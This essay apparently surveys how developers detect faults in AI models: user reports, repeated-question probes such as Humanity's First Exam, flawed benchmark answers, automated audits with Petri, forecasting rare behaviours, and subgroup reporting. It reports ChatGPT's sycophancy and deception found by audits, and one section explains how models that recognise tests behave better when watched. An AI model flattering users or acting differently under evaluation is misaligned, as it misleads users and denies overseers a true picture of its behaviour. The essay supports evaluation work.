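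Users are less reliable at identifying causes than at noticing faults. By late August 2025, some suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. They were right that the answers had got worse, but Anthropic says that it never reduces quality because of demand and that the bugs alone caused the decline.

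Reports of a decline can also be partly wrong. In autumn 2025, more and more people complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, was getting worse, although the company's main product metrics showed nothing unusual. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team assigned engineers to investigate full time, had all staff use the same set-up as customers, and sorted through more than 100 reports a day. A new feedback command let the team trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it.

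The Codex team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. People were increasingly using Codex in complicated set-ups and in conversations so long that the program had to summarise them repeatedly, which made it less accurate. The complaints were a poor measure of the overall trend, but they did lead the team to real bugs. One bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, for example from English to Korean, and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse.

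People can only report faults they see. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Claude Code user who said that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working with the tool, and who was more worried about automated workflows. If a program passes the model's output straight to another program, there may be nobody to notice a fault and report it.

Users may also enjoy the fault. In March 2025, a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew, the company's leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. In April, OpenAI restored a version it had released in late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that this version was also too sycophantic,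 but it had not provoked the same outcry.

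## Repeated questions and searches for rare failures

Developers can use targeted probes to look for a specific failure before release instead of waiting for users to report it. One of the simplest probes asks a model the same easy question several times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

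The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the five models' average fell to 85.8%.

### Sixteen correct answers

Humanity's First Exam groups its questions into 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, so one wrong answer out of 16 fails the family.

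If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right. The chance is 52% at 96% accuracy and 72% at 98%. The observed average pass rate of 85.8% is well above all of these, so the errors are not independent. The models tended to fail repeatedly in the same few families.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would have gotten all 16 answers right in 70% of families, but its strict score was 92.4%. At its error rate, 16 answers contain 0.35 errors on average. Only 7.6% of families had any errors, so those families must have averaged about 4.6 wrong answers out of 16.

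Developers can find clustered errors more easily than scattered ones because asking again will often reproduce them. The clustering also suggests that users cannot count on a second try to correct a wrong answer. But the five leading models solved every family at least once, so their failures do not show that they completely lacked the necessary ability.

The strict score falls as more tries have to be right, just as the share of flawless answers falls with length, so scores from tests with different numbers of tries are not comparable. Single-try accuracy is more relevant for someone who asks one question. Consistency matters more for a program that calls a model at every step, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

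With only 136 families, a strict score near 90% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Reducing that margin substantially would take more families, since more tries per question would have little effect on it.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Kelly and colleagues started with examples of simple mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They tried each one four times on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

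This selection makes sense for a probe meant to find faults, but it means the scores do not estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. A sample of ordinary easy questions would include many that none of the five models ever got wrong, so scores on it would probably be higher.

The filter is less strict than it may seem, because a single error is enough for a question to pass. If all five models had an independent 1% chance of error on every question, 18% of questions would produce at least one error in 20 answers. Those questions would be no harder than the rest, and the models would average 99% on them if tested again. The selected questions therefore include some that a model missed by chance, alongside others that models fail repeatedly.

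The choice of panel may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five models on the panel came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the filter had more chances to pick up weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models. If newer models share some of those weaknesses, this would help OpenAI, whose models had the two highest single-try scores. On the strict measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The choice of panel probably does not fully explain the large gaps between these models and Astra.

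Kelly and colleagues selected questions for human success as well as model failure. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The leading models scored higher on a single attempt, although their scores also include the variants. Comparing consistency would require people to answer the variants repeatedly too, and they would no doubt make some careless mistakes.

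*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of easy visual tasks, argues that researchers should establish, independently of model performance, what people can solve. Its 2,876 questions revealed consistent weaknesses in the models it tested, so selection alone is unlikely to have produced the visual failures in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers on that test. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Only 58% of the questions included an image, so the error rate on those questions was at least about twice the rate on text-only questions. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text, possibly because more reasoning cannot recover a detail the model missed in the picture.

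### The same question in different words

Models can also be inconsistent on questions that were not chosen to expose current models' weaknesses. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded questions from several benchmarks and tested about 20 models on each. The table gives the median across models.

| Benchmark | Right in original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording |
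|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |

On GSM8K, the median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Across models, this share ranged from 8% to 82%. The median model also correctly answered at least one rewording of 64% of the questions it had originally failed, so the original wording did not consistently help or hurt the models.

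A developer who sees only the 93.8% would not know that the model's success often depends on the phrasing. But as with repeated tries, the share of questions the model answers correctly in every wording will tend to fall as researchers add more wordings. Some failures may also come from the test itself, if a rewording is unclear or changes the meaning.

### Real failures hidden among faulty questions

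Faulty benchmark questions can hide a model's unreliability because developers can easily blame them for any remaining errors. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. A perfect model would score 95%, while a model that also fails 2% of the other questions would score about 93%. Developers who blame the reference answers for the whole shortfall would overlook the model's real failures.

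In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) argue that developers tend to consider a benchmark solved once scores level off at around 90% to 95%. They then move on to a harder one, so they have little reason to find out whether the last few errors are real.

Vendrow and colleagues took questions from 15 older benchmarks, gave them to several models, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. In SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, they removed 27 of 300 questions and corrected the answers to three others. One question states that a person had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags the person has, but the reference answer was 2.

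On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent model failures. But even after the clean-up, no model got every question right on most of the benchmarks. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models answered that "it" meant the pen instead of the coffee. Several models also made a consistent error with dates. When asked which of two events came second, they named the first more than 85% of the time.

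The models were from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones may no longer make these mistakes. The number of faulty questions is a minimum. Vendrow and colleagues did not inspect questions on which every model agreed with the reference answer, so they would have missed any wrong reference answer that all the models gave.

Newer benchmarks have faulty answers too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

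Consistency scoring increases the effect of wrong reference answers, because a single one would make every model that answered that question correctly fail the whole family of questions. Wrong reference answers probably explain few of the leading models' failures on *Humanity's First Exam*, since those models solved every family at least once.

### From hand-written checks to automated audits

Most of the questions discussed so far have short answers that a program can compare with a reference. Behaviours such as flattery need a different kind of test, but the idea of testing behaviours separately is older than chatbots. CheckList, a method Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, offered three kinds of test for language software.

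Developers can use three kinds of tests to check a program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases to check one basic skill, such as handling the phrase "not good". An invariance test changes a detail that should not matter, such as the name of a city, and checks that the result stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding a complaint about rude staff should not make the result more positive. Developers could produce many cases by writing a sentence with blanks and filling them in automatically.

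Templates work less well for long conversations with a chatbot, where a fault may appear only after several exchanges. Anthropic turned to automated audits because the number of possible behaviours far exceeds what researchers can test by hand. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool in which language models do most of the work:

1. A researcher describes a situation to investigate, such as a user who asks for an opinion on a bad plan and then argues with the answer.
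2. A model called the auditor writes the details and plays the user over several turns. It can also simulate tools, such as an email account.
3. The model under test responds as it would to a customer.
4. A third model reads the whole conversation and scores it for behaviours such as deception or sycophancy.

Petri's first tests covered 14 models and found problems including deception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit organisation. This change is useful because Petri tests Anthropic's own products, although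 anyone could already run it.

An audit can also use real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted in Willison (2026), used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations with Claude. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly.

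The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Spiritual questions rarely have an answer that a program can check, so a test of factual accuracy would not detect the sycophancy.

### How false alarms change the numbers

The classifier flagged 9% of conversations as sycophantic, but the true share depends on its error rates. Suppose it catches 90% of sycophantic conversations and also flags 5% of the others. If the true share is p, the flagged share is 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p), so a flagged share of 9% corresponds to a true share of about 4.7%. With the same error rates, the flagged share of 38% for spirituality corresponds to a true share of about 39%. The overall rate is therefore quite uncertain without measured error rates, but the difference between topics is more robust, unless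 the classifier makes more mistakes on some topics than on others.

False alarms are a bigger problem for rarer faults. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a certain fault, and a model judge catches 90% of those conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 100, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations would contain the fault.

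Such a judge can still be useful, because it reduces the number of conversations a person would need to read from 10,000 to about 109. But a developer should not report the number of alarms as the number of failures.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare for the test

A test may find no failures because it is too small. If a model fails on 0.3% of requests, there is a 5% chance that 1,000 random requests will produce no failures. Finding none in 1,000 requests is therefore compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million, which is little reassurance when even one failure would be dangerous.

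Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to get more information from a small test. They estimate how close each query comes to producing the behaviour, even if none actually does:

1. Collect test queries of the kind that people will send after release.
2. For each query, estimate its elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one answer will show the behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, the model's own token probabilities give p directly. There is no need to generate a million answers to detect a one-in-a-million chance.
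3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release. Among n queries, roughly one should be in the top 1/n, so set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.

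The forecast for the riskiest of n queries is

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which log S is approximately a straight line at high scores.

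The formula means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log pₙ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Another tenfold increase shrinks it to about 2.67, and one more to 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. In the original test, even the riskiest query would probably have produced only harmless answers.

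The riskiest query is not the only concern. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each independently have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

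The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, this rose to 86%. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new one. This matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

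The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. One reason for such large errors is that each line depends on only ten queries, so a different sample could give a quite different slope. The method seems useful for deciding which risks to investigate, but a single forecast is not enough to declare a model safe.

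Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a specific text or keyword, because this was quick to calculate. A model can word harmful help in many other ways, so this probability may differ from the actual risk.

The forecasts assume that each kind of query will be as common after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing both sets of queries from the same collection. Real users may send different queries than testers do, and people trying to misuse a model will change their approach when one attempt fails. Testing on queries from an early group of users would be more realistic, but would not account for later changes.

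Extrapolation cannot predict a failure if the tests never include the condition that triggers it. For example, Claude Code's idle-session bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. If every test session finished within minutes, none could trigger the bug, and there would be no upper tail to extrapolate from.

### Faults that nobody thought to look for

Critics often object that targeted probes find only what someone thought to look for. For example, OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, and a model judge may not flag a fault that is missing from its list.

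Researchers can reduce this problem by getting ideas from outside their own team. Kelly and colleagues used failures that the public had already noticed, and a competition on the website Kaggle offers $50,000 in prizes for more everyday questions that current models get wrong. Automated auditors also help by generating details and follow-up questions that a researcher might not have considered. A person reading the resulting conversations may then notice an unexpected fault.

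These methods widen the search but still depend on somebody recognising a failure. Mistakes that spread on social media are usually obvious and funny, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately selected for surprise. A slightly wrong dose in a medical answer is much less likely to spread, although it could do far more harm. That limitation is a good reason to combine probes with reading random outputs and user reports, but probes for known faults are still worth including because an average score may miss those faults too.

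A probe can also lose its value once developers know the questions, because a model trained on them may learn the answers without improving at the underlying skill. For this reason, 432 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are private. The public can inspect the other 112 to judge whether they are fair.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of ordinary conversations but in only 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it detects 80% of the tests, an audit will find flattery in 2.8% of conversations. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

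Test recognition is a much bigger problem for some probes than for others. Recognising a test probably won't stop a model from miscounting coffee mugs, because the model already gives the best count it can. But it may enable the model to avoid flattery or deception. Test recognition can also undermine forecasts of rare behaviours, because the same query may be less likely to elicit the behaviour in a test than after release.

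Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. *Petri 2.0* includes a classifier that flags implausible actions by the auditor. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, a later add-on called Dish simulates the conditions in which customers use a model.

In the example above, reducing recognition from 80% to 40% would raise the measured rate of flattery from 2.8% to 6.4%, closer to the true 10%. But it is hard to know how much recognition remains, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A low rate of problems in an audit is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

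Checking real conversations, as Anthropic did for personal guidance, largely avoids the problem because there is no artificial scenario to recognise. But users have already received the bad answers by the time the classifier finds them. A limited release exposes fewer people to bad answers but provides fewer conversations in which a rare failure could appear.

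## What the cases share, and how the three alternatives compare

Most of the faults described so far were not rare. The table sorts eleven of them by where they occurred, how common they were, what hid them and how they were found.

| Fault | Where it was | How common it was | What hid it | What found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual noise with a good FID | Whole image | Every image | Dilution, since FID keeps only means and covariances | Looking at the images, or a test that compares more than those two |
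| Wrong number of fingers | Part of a hand | About 1 image in 7 | Dilution within the image, feature blindness or both | A finger counter |
| Blurred tumour edge | A thin layer of the scan | Every altered scan | Probably dilution within the scan, feature blindness or both | A segmentation model run on each scan |
| Nonsense words | First ten tokens | Every text | Feature blindness | Features from other networks |
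| Wrong number in a translation | One word | 7% to 17% of numbers in translations chosen with COMET | Feature blindness | A script and a manual check |
| False claim in a long answer | One claim | About 6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers | Dilution | A check of each claim |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Tone of the whole answer | Many answers | Coverage gap | Users |
| Claude's wrong servers | Whole answers | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% at worst | Dilution | Users |
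| Claude's stray characters | A few characters | No published figure | Coverage gap | Users |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | Sessions resumed after an hour | Routine for some users only | Coverage gap | Users |
| Mistakes on easy questions | Usually a detail of a picture | 2% to 4% of the best models' answers | Dilution | Repeated questions and variants |

Six of these faults were common, so rarity cannot be the main reason why scores miss faults. But the table is not a fair sample. Researchers planted some of the faults, the ChatGPT and Claude cases became known because users could see that something was wrong, and faults that nobody has noticed are missing.

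### Each cause needs its own remedy

A developer can often identify the cause by planting the fault in good outputs. To test a score's response to six-fingered hands, for example, they could edit an extra finger into every picture in a set. If the score changes no more than it does between two unedited sets, either the features don't capture the finger or averaging within each picture has hidden it. If the score does change, the developer can repeat the test with the extra finger in one picture out of a hundred. If the change then disappears, dilution over the set is the likely cause. If the score still changes but routine evaluations have never shown a problem, the test prompts probably don't include hands.

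Adding samples does not help when a metric's features don't capture the failure. He and colleagues put nonsense at the start of every text, so a million more texts would have given much the same score. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a newer text metric, found the same weakness in MAUVE's usual last-token features. With those features, MAUVE fell to zero only when more than half of the tokens were repeats, but with features averaged over the whole text, it fell almost to zero at 10%. Averaging helped here because it gave the beginning of the text some weight.

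Adding more samples also doesn't help when the summary discards the difference. This is why the two-cluster features Chen built scored about the same as real photographs at both sample sizes.

Scoring each output separately is not enough either. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the study that introduced CountHalluSet, also tested MUSIQ, a network that rates one image at a time. Like FID, MUSIQ did not consistently reflect wrong finger counts. A per-instance check removes dilution across the set, but it still has to measure the kind of failure in question.

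Summarizing the same answers differently is sometimes enough to reveal failures hidden by dilution. Kelly and colleagues compared the share of question families that each model could solve with the share it solved every time. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across 18 models.

Better features do not make up for a missing test. For example, grading mathematics answers better would not have revealed ChatGPT's flattery, because those questions gave the model little opportunity to flatter anyone.

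### One wrong sentence in 2,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot's answers average 20 sentences, and one answer in 2,000 contains a sentence with a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong dose. The chatbot's accuracy per sentence is 99.9975%. The three alternatives differ greatly in how much work it takes to find the mistake with them.

Start with human rating of random answers. The chance of reading n answers without meeting the mistake is (1,999/2,000)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one case, this has to fall to 5%:

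n = log 0.05 / log(1,999/2,000) ≈ 5,990

People would therefore have to read about 6,000 answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling produces on average one case per 1/rate attempts, which is 2,000 here. However, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing none. The 6,000 figure assumes that readers never overlook the mistake. If they notice only 56% of cases, the share of planted nonsense that ESA annotators marked in translations, they would have to read about 10,700 answers.

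One or two cases do not establish how often a failure occurs. If 6,000 answers contain three mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 9,700 to 1 in 680.

Now suppose an automatic checker flags 90% of the answers that contain the mistake and 1% of those that don't. If 50 of 100,000 answers contain the mistake, the checker correctly flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 99,950. Only 45 of its roughly 1,045 flags, about 4%, are correct.

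Reading flagged answers is still much better than reading random ones, because a flagged answer is 86 times as likely to contain the mistake. Someone who read 1,045 random answers would have only a 41% chance of finding even one case. But the 1% false-alarm rate is hard to achieve. If the checker judges each of the 20 sentences separately, it can wrongly flag only about one good sentence in 2,000.

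A targeted probe needs far fewer answers if the developer has a good idea of what triggers the mistake. Suppose it mostly occurs when a user gives a child's weight in pounds, and asking only such questions raises the rate to 1 in 20. Then log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so 59 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

The probe does not measure how often these mistakes occur in ordinary use. If such questions make up 0.1% of requests, they cause a mistake in one answer out of 20,000, a tenth of the total. If they make up 1%, they account for all of it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) separates estimating how often a rare event occurs from exploring what it looks like. A probe is mainly useful for exploration.

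*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces more failures while keeping track of their true rate. The model starts many answers to one prompt. At set points, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the failure. It copies answers in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

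Suppose 100 unfinished answers have a weight of 0.01 each and two look risky. The method might continue 50 risky answers with a weight of 0.0004 each and 50 others with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the risky answers fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Continuing only the original two would probably have produced no failures. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any grouping, though a poor grouping makes it less precise. The method needs an automatic score for the failure, and their version also needs access to the model's internal features. Each estimate covers only one prompt, whereas users send millions of different ones.

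An A/B test is by far the least efficient option here. Suppose only the new version makes the mistake, ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each mistake lowers a rating by 3 points. The average falls by 3/2,000, or 0.0015. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the standard formula for the number of ratings per version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.0015² ≈ 7 million

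Even this is optimistic, since many users would not recognise a wrong dose and so would not lower their rating. Summarising the ratings differently, by counting those more than 3 points below the old average, would help somewhat, but it would take about 370,000 ratings per version if ratings follow a bell curve.

| Method | Outputs needed | Answers people read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random human review | 5,990 | 5,990 | 95% chance of an example, and a rough rate |
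| Automatic checker, with people reading the flags | 6,656 | About 70 | 95% chance of an example, and a rough rate if the share it misses is known |
| Targeted probe | 59 | 59 | 95% chance of an example, but no ordinary rate |
| A/B test on average ratings | 7 million per version | None | 80% chance of detecting a lower average, with no example |

The probe is the obvious choice for a developer who already suspects what triggers the mistake. If they know what the mistake looks like but not when it happens, the checker is better. Random reading takes a lot of work, but it can also reveal a fault nobody was looking for.

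### A combined procedure

The methods work better together. For the same 1-in-2,000 mistake, a developer could:

1. Compute the usual aggregate metrics for the new version, and investigate any clear decline first.
2. Run the checker on 100,000 ordinary answers and have people read the 1,045 or so that it flags. They should confirm about 45 mistakes.
3. Plant similar mistakes in 200 good answers to measure how many the checker catches. If it flags 180, it catches about 90%, give or take four percentage points. Dividing 45 by 0.9 gives 50 mistakes in 100,000 answers, or 1 in 2,000.
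4. Read 500 random answers that the checker passed. They will probably not contain this mistake, since only about five cases remain among 99,000 answers, but they may reveal another fault.
5. Look for what the 45 confirmed cases have in common, and turn it into a probe.
6. Fix the fault and run the probe again. With 59 clean answers, the developer can be fairly confident only that the rate on such prompts is below 1 in 20. Showing that it is below 1 in 200 takes 598.
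7. After release, read individual complaints and repeat the check on new answers.

People read about 1,500 ordinary answers in steps 2 and 4 instead of all 100,000. The estimate in step 3 is the weakest part, because planted mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones. If the checker catches only 60% of real mistakes, the 45 confirmed cases imply 75 in total.

### Reporting results by subgroup

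A developer can also report separate averages for different kinds of input or user, which gives more detail than a single score without requiring a verdict on every output. If all the wrong doses occur in the 1% of answers about children's medicine, the rate in that group is 1 in 20. An A/B test limited to the group needs about 850 ratings per version, roughly the number expected from that group in 85,000 ratings overall.

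The best-known warning about leaving subgroups out comes from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for unlabelled subgroups that can affect a model's performance. They studied software that reads X-rays rather than generating them, but in either case an average can hide poor performance on a subgroup.

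One model for detecting collapsed lungs had an overall ROC AUC of 0.87 (guessing gives 0.5). It scored 0.94 on cases with a chest drain but only 0.77 on those without. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the test cases had one. The model therefore did worse on patients whom doctors had not yet treated, who most needed the diagnosis.

A radiologist discovered this by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. That approach depends on someone recognising the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing the groups in advance, and found that a hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. But such a list can include only groups its author thinks of, and small groups give imprecise results. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure reflects about four missed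 cases.

In the third approach, an algorithm grouped the images by the model's own features and compared the groups' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error group, a difference a person would probably notice. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the known subgroups.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason why such grouping can fail. Networks learn to ignore variation that is irrelevant to their task, so their features may leave out the difference that causes the errors, which is another form of feature blindness. Grouping by recorded attributes such as age avoids that problem, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the groups in which medical models fail do not always match the information developers have.

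Language models raise a similar difficulty. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey research on knowledge that is rare in training data, including minority languages, local law and uncommon diseases. They observe that accuracy for the worst group is often far below the average, yet leaderboards rarely report results by group. But the field has no stable definition of rare knowledge. A fact that seldom appears on the web may be basic to a materials scientist, and grouping questions by frequency would put it with obscure trivia.

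Even a well-defined weak group may contain only a small share of the errors. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by skill and looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the problems. They found one such skill for GPT-4o, which accounted for only 11.2% of its errors, and five for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which together accounted for 37.6%. Automatic methods had mixed success in rediscovering these groups.

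Testing more groups produces more false alarms. With 100 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate, about five will look worse by chance. It can also leave few answers in each group. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a developer with 100,000 answers would have an average of about 98 for each. It is more practical to choose a few groups in advance where errors would do the most harm, and to check any other suspicious group on new data.

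### The case for aggregate metrics

Aggregate metrics are better than individual inspection at detecting small changes that affect every answer. Suppose all the answers get slightly worse and the average rating falls by 0.05 points. By the same formula as before, an A/B test needs about 6,300 ratings per version to detect this. Someone reading single answers probably wouldn't notice the change, because ordinary ratings vary by about 20 times as much.

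FID proved useful in this way for blurred and badly deformed hands, even though it failed on finger counts. It also takes so little compute that it can be run on every new version. A metric can rank models well without detecting every flaw. MAUVE, for example, ranked text generators much as people did.

Averages also keep developers from overreacting to anecdotes. Suppose reviewers read 6,000 answers from each of two versions and find one dangerous mistake in the old version and three in the new one. This is weak evidence that the new version is worse, even though the observed rate tripled, because if the two versions were equally reliable, four mistakes would split at least this unevenly five times out of eight. Posting the three mistakes on social media would make them more memorable but would not strengthen the evidence.

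Some faults exist only in the set as a whole. Deo and colleagues took an even mix of brain scans from two scanners and shifted it to as much as 90–10. FID and related metrics generally changed, while the estimated segmentation score stayed between 0.901 and 0.909, close to its original 0.907. Every scan was real, so checking scans individually could not have found a fault. But they also report that FID and the related metrics seemed to improve when they removed scans with the rarest of three blood-vessel patterns, about a fifth of the set. A developer who relied on those metrics might have preferred a generator that left out patients with that pattern.

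An aggregate metric can also preserve individual results. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) proposes metrics that are computed by first judging each output. One metric, α-precision, is the share of generated examples that resemble the most typical fraction α of the real data. A developer can report that share and then inspect or discard the examples that failed. But unusual examples are not always faulty. With α set to 0.9, the most unusual tenth of real patients would also fail, so automatic filtering could remove rare diseases from a training set.

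### When a rare error outweighs a better average

If the benefits and harms are of the same kind, a developer can compare them directly. Suppose a new version saves users ten seconds per answer but makes a mistake in one answer out of 2,000. Users then save 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, for each mistake. The new version is still better if a mistake usually takes less time than that to find and correct. That might well be true of a broken spreadsheet formula, but a wrong dose that injures a child is a different kind of harm, and it is hard to see how any number of saved seconds could make up for it.

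Heavier use produces more failures but also proportionally more good answers, so it does not change the balance between them when harms simply add up. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day, and a 1-in-2,000 failure 1.25 million times. The scale of use does matter if a single failure would be a disaster, or if identical errors do more damage together, for example when thousands of programmers install the same insecure code.

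It also matters who is harmed and whether they can detect the error. The lung model was weak mainly on untreated patients, and its high score on everyone else did not help them. Stray Thai characters in an English answer are annoying but obvious, whereas a wrong dose in a fluent sentence may look normal.

Setting a separate limit on severe errors is safer than giving them extra weight in an average. A developer might decide before testing that dangerous mistakes must occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers, and withhold any version that fails, however good its other scores. Showing with 95% confidence that a version meets this limit takes about 30,000 test answers with no dangerous mistakes.

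*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an estimated failure rate that is too low can miss real failures, while one that is too high can cause false alarms and misdirect checking effort. For a wrong dose, an underestimate is clearly worse, so the developer should judge the version by the upper end of the plausible range. If 30,000 answers contain one dangerous mistake, the best estimate is 1 in 30,000, but the upper 95% limit is about 1 in 6,300, which is too high for the version to pass.
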